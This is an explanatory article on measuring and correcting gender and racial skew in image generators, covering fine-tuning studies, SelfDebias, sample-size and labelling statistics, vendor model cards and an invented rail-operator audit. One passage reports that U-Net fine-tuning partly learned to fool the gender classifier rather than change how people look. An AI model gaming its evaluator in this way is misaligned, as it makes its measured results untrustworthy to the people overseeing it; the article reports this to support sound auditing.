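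Fine-tuning the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowered its gender skew score from 0.67 to 0.23. The score is the gap between men's and women's shares of the pictures for each job, averaged over jobs, so the majority gender's average share fell from about 84% to 62%. With 60 pictures per job, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 by chance. The test jobs were not used in fine-tuning, so the correction also works for jobs that a lookup table would miss because nobody had listed them.

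Tuning both the text encoder and the U-Net gave the lowest score, 0.17, but this score was not the most trustworthy. Tuning the U-Net sometimes damaged skin texture and produced people whom the classifier labelled as one gender although they looked like the other, because the model had partly learned to change the classifier's output rather than people's appearance. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend changing the text encoder or a learned prompt prefix. A prefix of five vectors scored 0.24, almost as good as the tuned text encoder.

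The racial correction worked less well on realistic prompts. Tuning for gender and race together lowered the race score from 0.42 to 0.09 on the standard test prompts, but only from 0.39 to 0.30 on 40 prompts taken from real captions, such as one for an oil painting of a philosopher. If the three smaller groups are equal in size, the latter drop means the largest group's share fell from about 84% to 70%.

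### Balancing clusters without labels

SelfDebias, which Korada and colleagues introduced in December 2025, needs no list of genders or races. It works on the bottleneck activations of a U-Net, known as the h-space, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Preparation takes 2,000 pictures generated from a prompt such as "a photo of a person". A small network learns to predict each finished picture's CLIP image vector from the bottleneck activations, and a clustering algorithm groups the predicted vectors. For faces, the two main clusters match men and women.

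During generation, the method estimates how strongly each picture belongs to each cluster and averages this over the batch. It then changes the activations to reduce

Σ P · log(P / U)

where P is a cluster's average share in the batch and U is its target share. With two clusters, both targets are one half. A batch at 78% and 22% gives 0.17, and an even one gives 0.

For images of faces, the gender FD fell from 0.317 to 0.009, which is almost an even split. Clusters learned from the prompt "a photo of a person" also reduced the skew in images of occupations. For doctors, a score that runs from 0 (even) to 1 (one gender only) fell from 0.78 to 0.18, so the majority gender's share dropped from about 89% to 59%.

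However, P is an average, so it is 0.5 both for a batch with half men and half women and for a batch in which every face is halfway between the clusters. FD can't distinguish these cases either if the classifier reports probabilities. Korada and colleagues' sample pictures show recognisable men and women, so blended faces can't fully explain their result. Blending is still a risk with this type of correction. Shen and colleagues noticed more faces with mixed male and female features when they fine-tuned on several kinds of prompt at once, even though their method gives each picture a definite target.

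SelfDebias also cannot distinguish the clusters that matter from those that don't. For "a peaceful moment", it reduced the number of scenes without people from 20 to 16 out of 32, though nobody had asked for that change. It can only balance what the model already generates, so if 2,000 pictures of nurses contain no men, there is no male cluster to move toward. That may be why the clusters for jobs came from pictures of a "person". The method requires a U-Net, which rules out FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.

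### How a correction gets left out

A correction applied outside the image model, such as prompt rewriting, works only on requests that pass through it. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes two routes for developers, a direct interface for single pictures and a conversational one in which a chat model calls the image tool. A company that tests pictures in the chat product and then builds on the direct interface can lose the chat model's prompt rewriting. OpenAI warned in 2023 that ChatGPT and the developer interface sometimes had different safeguards for DALL·E 3 and could produce different results.

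Users of downloadable models can easily leave out the correction. Fair Diffusion and SelfDebias never change the weights, so anyone who runs the same files with a standard sampler gets the original skew. Friedrich and colleagues accept this and describe Fair Diffusion as a way to control an unfair model. Fine-tuning is more durable, but Shen and colleagues published their corrections as adaptors, small sets of extra weights that load on top of Stable Diffusion. A user who downloads only the original model won't have them.

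A correction can also stop working when the model is replaced. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 in October 2026, so customers using it had to move to another model. A diversity instruction that worked on the old model might overshoot or do almost nothing on the new one. Raza and colleagues saw both results across their five models.

### What a gender head-count misses

Balancing gender does not automatically balance other attributes. Shen and colleagues tested several targets on the same model. In the table, 0 means an even split, and "older people" are those the classifier labeled as about 40 or older.

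| Fine-tuned for | Gender score | Race score | Older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.42 | 20.2% |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | – |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | – |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 14.7% |
| Gender, race and age | 0.15 | 0.09 | 24.8% |

The gender correction left race about as skewed as before, and the race correction made the gender skew slightly worse. Correcting both reduced the share of older people by more than a quarter. The training penalises only the differences it measures, so the model can change any other attribute that helps it reach the target. Adding a goal of 25% older people fixed the age problem on average, but a developer would have to notice the drop in older people before adding that goal.

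SelfDebias also did better on gender than on other attributes. When Korada and colleagues used finer clusters to balance several attributes at once, the FD fell to 0.015 for gender, but only from 0.387 to 0.237 for race and from 0.488 to 0.272 for age. Image quality also got worse, with the Fréchet Inception Distance rising from 72 to 87. The finer clusters mixed race, age and other features, so spreading images evenly across clusters did not spread them evenly across racial groups.

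How people are depicted is a particular problem for prompt rewriting. A program that changes "an engineer" to "a female engineer" could equalize the number of men and women while adding women who are shown posing, a pattern Chakraborty and colleagues found. Their averaging correction narrows the gap in depiction but does not change how many women appear.

Shen and colleagues' method might carry over less of this pattern. Its classifier uses only the face, and a penalty discourages changes elsewhere, so the method could turn a picture of a man at work into one of a woman doing the same task. Their scores can't show whether this happens because they measure who is in the picture and its overall similarity to the original, not what the person is doing.

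## How to test a model before deployment

A correction that balances a model's pictures of doctors may have little effect on its pictures of nurses, and a prompt instruction may stop working when the vendor replaces the model. Deployers therefore need to test the whole system they plan to use, on the jobs their users will request. For most of the test, they only need to be able to send prompts and save the pictures.

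### Setting the target, jobs and wordings

The intended use determines the baseline. The deployer should write down the baseline and the acceptable distance from it before generating any images, because a flattering baseline is easy to pick afterwards. In the US figures that Gupta and Brown use, women are 8% of firefighters. A model that draws women as 10% of firefighters is 40 points below parity but two points above the workforce share.

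The list of jobs should come from real or expected requests. If users can type any job, the sample should include jobs held mostly by men, jobs held mostly by women and some in between. Gupta and Brown included near-balanced occupations to see whether the models would produce a gender imbalance even where the workforce has none. Some jobs have no matching statistic. US labour data has no category for babysitters, for example, so Gupta and Brown used the figure for childcare workers.

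Test prompts should also be worded the way users word theirs. Klassert and colleagues used direct prompts that name the job, indirect prompts that describe it ("a person who manages finances for others as a profession") and prompts for groups. In all five models, the indirect and group prompts together produced a more even gender split than the direct ones. A test that used only descriptions would make a model look more balanced than it is for users who type "accountant".

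### Fixing the configuration

The test pictures should come from the set-up users will have, including the model version, system prompt, prompt rewriting, sampler, number of steps, picture size and filters. If users can change the guidance strength, the test should cover the lowest and highest settings as well as the default, since guidance can change the gender split.

Filters can change the result by removing more pictures of one group than another. Suppose a model draws equal numbers of men and women, but a filter blocks 20% of the pictures of women and 5% of the pictures of men. Women's share of the delivered pictures is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.475), or about 46%. The tester should therefore count refusals and missing pictures for each job. When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 through a chat model, some prompts never reached the image generator, and the company rescaled the remaining results to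 add up to 100%.

Each record should include the original prompt, any rewritten prompt, the seed and the settings. Without them, testers can't tell whether a later change in the results comes from the model or from the test.

### How many pictures to generate

For a share p measured on n independent pictures, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

If half of a model's pictures for a job show women, a sample of 100 pictures estimates that share with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.05, or 9.8 percentage points either way. With 20 pictures the margin is 21.9 points, so if ten of them show women, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%.

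The formula fails when no women appear, because it then gives a margin of zero. The tester can instead find the largest true share of women, p, that would still produce no women in 5% of tests. For 100 pictures, solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3%.

| Pictures per job | Margin near an even split | Largest plausible share of women if none appear |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.9 points | 14% |
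| 50 | 13.9 points | 6% |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 3% |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.3% |

These figures assume independent pictures. Gupta and Brown reused the same 20 seeds for every wording, so their 100 pictures of a job apparently come from only 20 sets of starting noise. If pictures that share a seed tend to show the same gender, the effective sample is smaller than 100. The usual correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1) · r, where m is the number of pictures per seed and r is the correlation between pictures that share a seed. With m = 5 and r = 0.2, 100 pictures are equivalent to about 56 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 9.8 to 13 points. Using new seeds for each wording avoids this problem.

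A margin of error applies only to the prompt wordings tested. A thousand pictures generated from "a photo of an engineer" give a precise estimate for that prompt but not for "an engineer at work", so the tester should report the result for each wording as well as the average.

### Labelling the people

Human labelling is affordable for a few thousand pictures. Two annotators can label each picture independently, and a third can settle disagreements. They should not see the prompt, because knowing that a picture is supposed to show a nurse could influence the label.

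A high rate of agreement can mislead when almost everyone in the pictures has the same perceived gender. Suppose each annotator labels 95% of the people as men. They would agree on 90.5% of pictures by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the annotators agree on 96% of pictures, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

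Annotators also need an "uncertain" option. If 100 pictures show 30 women, 60 men and 10 people whom annotators can't classify, dropping the 10 gives 33% women, but the share could be anywhere from 30% to 40%. The tester should report that range and the number of uncertain pictures for each job. Klassert and colleagues automatically excluded pictures in which the face was hidden or missing. Such a rule could remove many pictures of surgeons in masks or firefighters in breathing gear and change the shares for those jobs.

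Automatic classifiers can introduce errors when they assign a gender to every image. Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace with a setting that makes it return a gender even if it finds no face, which may have added errors to the disputed results for nurses.

Even a good classifier distorts small shares. If it is right with probability a for both men and women, the observed share of women is

observed share = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − a)

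With a true share of 3% and an accuracy of 96%, this is 0.03 × 0.96 + 0.97 × 0.04 = 0.068, or 6.8%. More than half of the apparent women are mislabelled men. At a true share of 50%, the errors cancel and the observed share is also 50%. A tester who knows the accuracy can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed share − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

For 6.8%, this gives (0.068 − 0.04) / 0.92, or 3%.

Testers rarely know the accuracy that well. Gupta and Brown's manual check agreed with DeepFace on 48 of 50 pictures, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 87% to 99%. At 87%, a job whose pictures showed no women would appear to have 13% women. The accuracy may also differ between men and women, or between jobs. A better check uses separate samples of the pictures labelled as men and as women for each job. If the classifier labels only seven of 100 engineers as women, a person can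 check all seven in a minute.

### Groups within groups

Shares by gender and by race can both look balanced while some combinations are missing. If a model draws 50 white women and 50 Black men, half of the people are women and half are Black, but none are Black women.

Testing combinations of gender and race takes more pictures. Two genders and four racial groups make eight combinations, each with a 12.5% share in an even split. With 100 pictures, the margin of error on each share is about 6.5 points, more than half the share. Measuring a group that makes up 5% of the pictures to within two points takes about 460 pictures. If that is too many to generate for every job, the tester can pool similar jobs for this analysis only and state which ones were pooled.

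### From measurements to a decision

Each job needs its own result, because a pooled average can hide opposite skews. But testing many jobs increases the risk of false alarms. If a model meets the target exactly in 20 jobs and the tester uses the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one job will appear to miss it. Gupta and Brown used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the results a tester calls significant. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by m, and treats it and all smaller ones as significant.

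A failure to find a significant skew does not show that the model is balanced, since a small test can miss a large skew. A rule with three outcomes avoids this mistake. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, calculate a confidence interval for the distance from the target and compare it with a tolerance set in advance:

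- supported, if the whole interval is within the tolerance
- violated, if the whole interval is outside it
- inconclusive, if the interval crosses the limit

If the tolerance is ten points either side of parity, 50 women in 100 pictures only just passes, because the interval of 40.2% to 59.8% barely fits between 40% and 60%. A result of 45 women is inconclusive and would need to be resolved by generating more pictures.

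A new test is needed after any change to the model, system prompt, template, filters or sampler. Reusing the seeds, where the product allows it, makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a vendor updates a model and the deployer repeats 400 prompts with the same seeds. In 30 cases a woman becomes a man, and in ten a man becomes a woman, so women's share falls by five percentage points. With two unrelated samples of 400, the margin of error on that difference would be about seven points, too wide to confirm the fall. McNemar's test uses only the 40 cases that changed, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. OpenAI used this test to compare policy violations, not demographics, between ChatGPT Images 2.5 and its predecessor.

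### Estimating other guidance strengths without new pictures

Testing several guidance strengths multiplies the number of pictures. Rahman and colleagues tried to avoid generating most of them by training a small, fast model to imitate how perceived gender develops during denoising. They call this a causal abstraction, a simple model that should give the same answer as a complicated one to a particular causal question. Here the question is how setting the guidance strength changes the gender scores of the finished pictures. The method has four steps:

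1. Run Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt with 1,000 seeds at each of six guidance strengths from 0 to 9.
2. Decode the unfinished picture at every step and use CLIP to score it from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine).
3. Using 800 of the seeds, train a transformer to predict the next score from up to 25 earlier scores, the step and the guidance strength.
4. For a new strength, begin with a score for the starting noise and let the transformer produce the remaining scores, ending with one for a picture that the image generator never makes.

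A single score captures very little about an unfinished picture. When the researchers matched pictures whose scores at one step differed by less than 0.005, the final scores still varied widely. The transformer therefore predicts a range of possible next scores and draws one at random. It cannot predict how a particular picture will turn out, but it may still get the overall distribution of scores right.

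The overall distribution is enough for this question because the tester sets the guidance strength independently of the starting noise, so any systematic difference between strengths must be an effect of the setting. Rahman and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer if the transformer reproduces the distribution of scores accurately. The proof does not cover other interventions, such as altering the picture halfway through generation.

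The test covered three prompts, for a lawyer, a librarian and a scientist, at eight new strengths from 2 to 20. The error measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the simulated scores would have to move to match the real ones. It ranged from 0.010 to 0.093, so the average gender score was never off by more than 0.093. In 18 of the 24 combinations, the distance was no larger than resampling the real scores would commonly produce.

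That criterion depends on how much the real scores vary. The simulation for lawyers passed at strength 2 with a distance of 0.056. The one for librarians failed at strength 12 at a distance of only 0.014, apparently because the librarians' scores hardly vary. The worst error was for scientists at strength 20, far beyond the range used in training.

Once the simulator is built, a simulated score takes 0.259 seconds and a real picture takes 5.035, so the method is 19.4 times faster. But building the simulator is slow. The 6,000 training and validation runs for one prompt, plus 1,600 runs to check the new strengths, take at least 10.6 hours at 5.035 seconds each. Generating 1,000 real pictures at each of the eight strengths would take 11.2 hours. The method therefore saves almost no time in a single audit of that size, and is worthwhile only if the tester examines many more strengths. A smaller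 test with 100 real pictures per strength would take just over an hour.

The researchers then ran a full audit with a target of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.10, using only simulated scores. The table gives the interval for the largest distance from the target at any strength.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With the StayFair correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37–0.47, violated | 0.16–0.26, violated |
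| Librarian | 0.41–0.51, violated | 0.34–0.44, violated |
| Scientist | 0.07–0.17, inconclusive | 0.04–0.14, inconclusive |

These intervals account for chance in the simulated sample but not for errors in the simulator. The conclusion about unmodified lawyers holds because even an error of 0.056 would leave a distance of at least 0.31. For scientists, the simulator's error can be almost as large as the tolerance, so real pictures could settle the question but more simulated scores could not.

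The scores are also averages of CLIP's probabilities, not counts of people, so ambiguous faces could score the same as an even mix, as they could with SelfDebias.

### What internal tests add

Examining a model's internals helps most after the model has failed an output test. To locate the skew, a tester can repeat the same prompts and seeds while changing one component at a time. If a job's pictures show 95% men with normal guidance and 90% men with guidance off, lowering the guidance will not fix the skew. If replacing the job's text embedding with a balanced one brings the share of men near 50%, correcting the embedding is a promising option, although this doesn't prove that the embedding caused the skew.

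Internal measurements can also suggest which untested jobs to examine. Calculating the gender lean of a text embedding takes far less time than generating 100 pictures, so a deployer could screen hundreds of job titles. But these measurements are too unreliable to show that a job needs no further testing, since neither CLIP's leans nor the gaps in h-space matched the pictures for every job.

Testing can also show where a correction acts. If a vendor describes a downloadable model as balanced, the deployer can load the weights with a standard sampler and no prompt rewriting. If the skew comes back, the correction was outside the weights. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning can show that something changed, but people still have to look at the images. Fine-tuning can teach a model to produce images that a classifier labels differently, even though the people depicted look the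 same as before.

Internal tests can't replace the output test. A probe may find gender information that the model does not use, and the denoiser's activations can't show what a filter will block or which of four pictures a user will choose.

| Tester | Usual access |
|---|---|
| Customer of a closed product | Prompts and pictures, sometimes the seed, guidance strength or rewritten prompt |
| User of a downloadable model | Also the weights and activations, but rarely the training data |
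| Developer | Everything, including training data and earlier versions |
| Outside auditor of a closed model | Whatever the developer or a regulator provides |

Rahman and colleagues propose a way for outsiders to audit the model without running it. The developer would record the denoising runs and hand them over with the prompts, guidance strengths, seeds, sampler settings and evidence of which model produced them. The auditor would then train and check the simulator independently. This still requires a way to confirm that the recordings come from the model that customers use. The paper does not cover the auditor's independence or public reporting.

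### What developers publish

In March 2025, OpenAI published demographic results for GPT-4o's image generator in its system-card addendum. The company tested prompts for single people and for groups, such as three construction workers. Men made up 56% of the people in the group pictures, and every group prompt produced both genders at least once in 20 attempts. In the single-person pictures, 59% of people had light skin, 29% medium, 12% dark and none very dark. DALL·E 3's figures were 90% light, 10% medium and none darker.

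OpenAI also reported a gender entropy of 0.27 for single-person prompts, where an even split would score 1. If every prompt produced the overall split of 79% men and 21% women, the entropy would be 0.74. Many prompts must therefore produce a much more skewed split than the total.

OpenAI's other main measure, the percentage of prompts that produce more than one group, depends heavily on the number of pictures generated per prompt. If each picture had a 5% chance of showing a woman, a prompt would produce both genders in 64% of tests with 20 pictures and 99% of tests with 100. The addendum gives sample prompts but no results for individual jobs, so a customer cannot use it to find out how the model draws engineers. OpenAI did not define a correct balance, and described defaults suited to each user's location as an eventual goal.

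*Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), a service card from Amazon Web Services (AWS), reports a gender disparity below 5% in each of 14 occupations, including CEO, teacher, judge and social worker. On prompts for retail products that needed a human face, the model drew 52% women and 48% men. AWS says it designed the model to give diverse results without specifying a desired distribution.

The occupation result is impressive if it holds, but the card does not define "disparity" or give the number of pictures. If it means the difference between the shares of men and women, women must make up between 47.5% and 52.5% of the pictures for every job. Confirming that would require a margin of error well below 2.5 points, and even a margin of 2.5 points requires about 1,500 pictures per job. AWS recommends that customers test the model on their own content. The model has since reached the end-of-life date of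 30 September 2026 given in AWS's *Nova Canvas* documentation, so the card does not help anyone choose a current product.

Other cards contain less. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) states that specialised teams independent of the developers evaluated "representation", but gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) report detailed scores for picture quality and editing. Both evaluations covered the diversity of artistic styles, but neither card reports a test of the diversity of people. Both refer readers to the underlying language model's card for further safety information.

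OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) covers biological risks and attempts to produce prohibited pictures. Neither it nor the later card for version 2.5 gives gender or race shares for open prompts. The companies may have run such tests without publishing the results, but customers who want figures for these models have to measure them or rely on outside audits.

### An invented recruitment-poster tool

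Suppose that Northbank Rail, an invented train operator, wants station managers to generate recruitment posters for six jobs. A manager picks a job and a background, and the tool sends a prompt to a downloadable model with fixed guidance and a fixed number of steps. Northbank wants its posters to invite men and women equally, and sets three criteria before the test:

- Women make up between 40% and 60% of the people in each job.
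- Within each job, the percentages of men and women shown doing the work differ by at most ten points.
- At least 20% of all the people are not perceived as white, since the figure for local residents is 25%, and women make up 40% to 60% of them.

The test uses four prompt wordings per job and 100 new seeds for each wording, which gives 400 pictures per job and 2,400 in total. Two employees label every picture without seeing the prompt. At ten seconds per picture, this takes each of them just under seven hours. To keep the risk of any false alarm across the six jobs near 5%, Northbank uses wider intervals, which extend about 6.6 percentage points either way when the split is close to even.

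| Job | Women, original tool | Interval | Verdict | Women, corrected tool | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train driver | 3% | 1–6% | Violated | 47.5% | 41–54% |
| Track engineer | 7% | 4–11% | Violated | 48.5% | 42–55% |
| Control-room operator | 43% | 37–50% | Inconclusive | 50.8% | 44–57% |
| Conductor | 59% | 52–65% | Inconclusive | 49.3% | 43–56% |
| Cleaner | 75% | 69–80% | Violated | 51.3% | 45–58% |
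| Customer assistant | 93% | 89–96% | Violated | 52.3% | 46–59% |

Women are 47% of the people in the 2,400 original pictures, so the tool would have passed a test that pooled all the pictures, even though it draws almost no female drivers. The original pictures also fail on race, because only 9% of the people are not perceived as white, and women are 19% of that group.

Northbank changes the tool to add a gender and an ethnicity to the prompt for each picture. The tool picks the gender at random, with equal odds, and the ethnicity according to the local population. In a new set of 2,400 pictures, all six jobs meet the gender criterion. People not perceived as white make up 24.5% (plus or minus about two points), and 48% of them are women (plus or minus four points).

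The corrected tool still fails on how it shows drivers. Of the 210 male drivers, 168 (80%) are at the controls, compared with 108 of the 190 female drivers (57%). The gap is 23 points, with an interval of 11 to 35. Results for the other five jobs are inconclusive, because with about 200 people of each gender, the margin of error on such a gap is more than ten points.

Northbank therefore writes the activity into every template. The driver template now specifies a person "seated at the controls, looking at the track ahead". In a third set, 96% of male drivers and 94% of female drivers are at the controls, and the interval for the gap runs from −4 to 8 points. The other jobs also meet the limit, and the first and third criteria are still met.

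In a pilot, Northbank then finds a problem outside the model. Managers see four pictures and choose one, and only 36 of the first 120 posters (30%) show women. The 95% interval, 22% to 38%, is below the target. Northbank changes the tool to supply one picture per request and lets managers redraw the background but not the person. Of the next 200 posters, 97 show women (48.5%, 95% interval 42% to 55%).

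Northbank approves the tool for all six jobs. It locks the model version, templates and settings, and will repeat the 2,400 prompts with the same seeds before changing any of them. Managers who want to advertise a seventh job have to wait until Northbank has tested 400 pictures of it.
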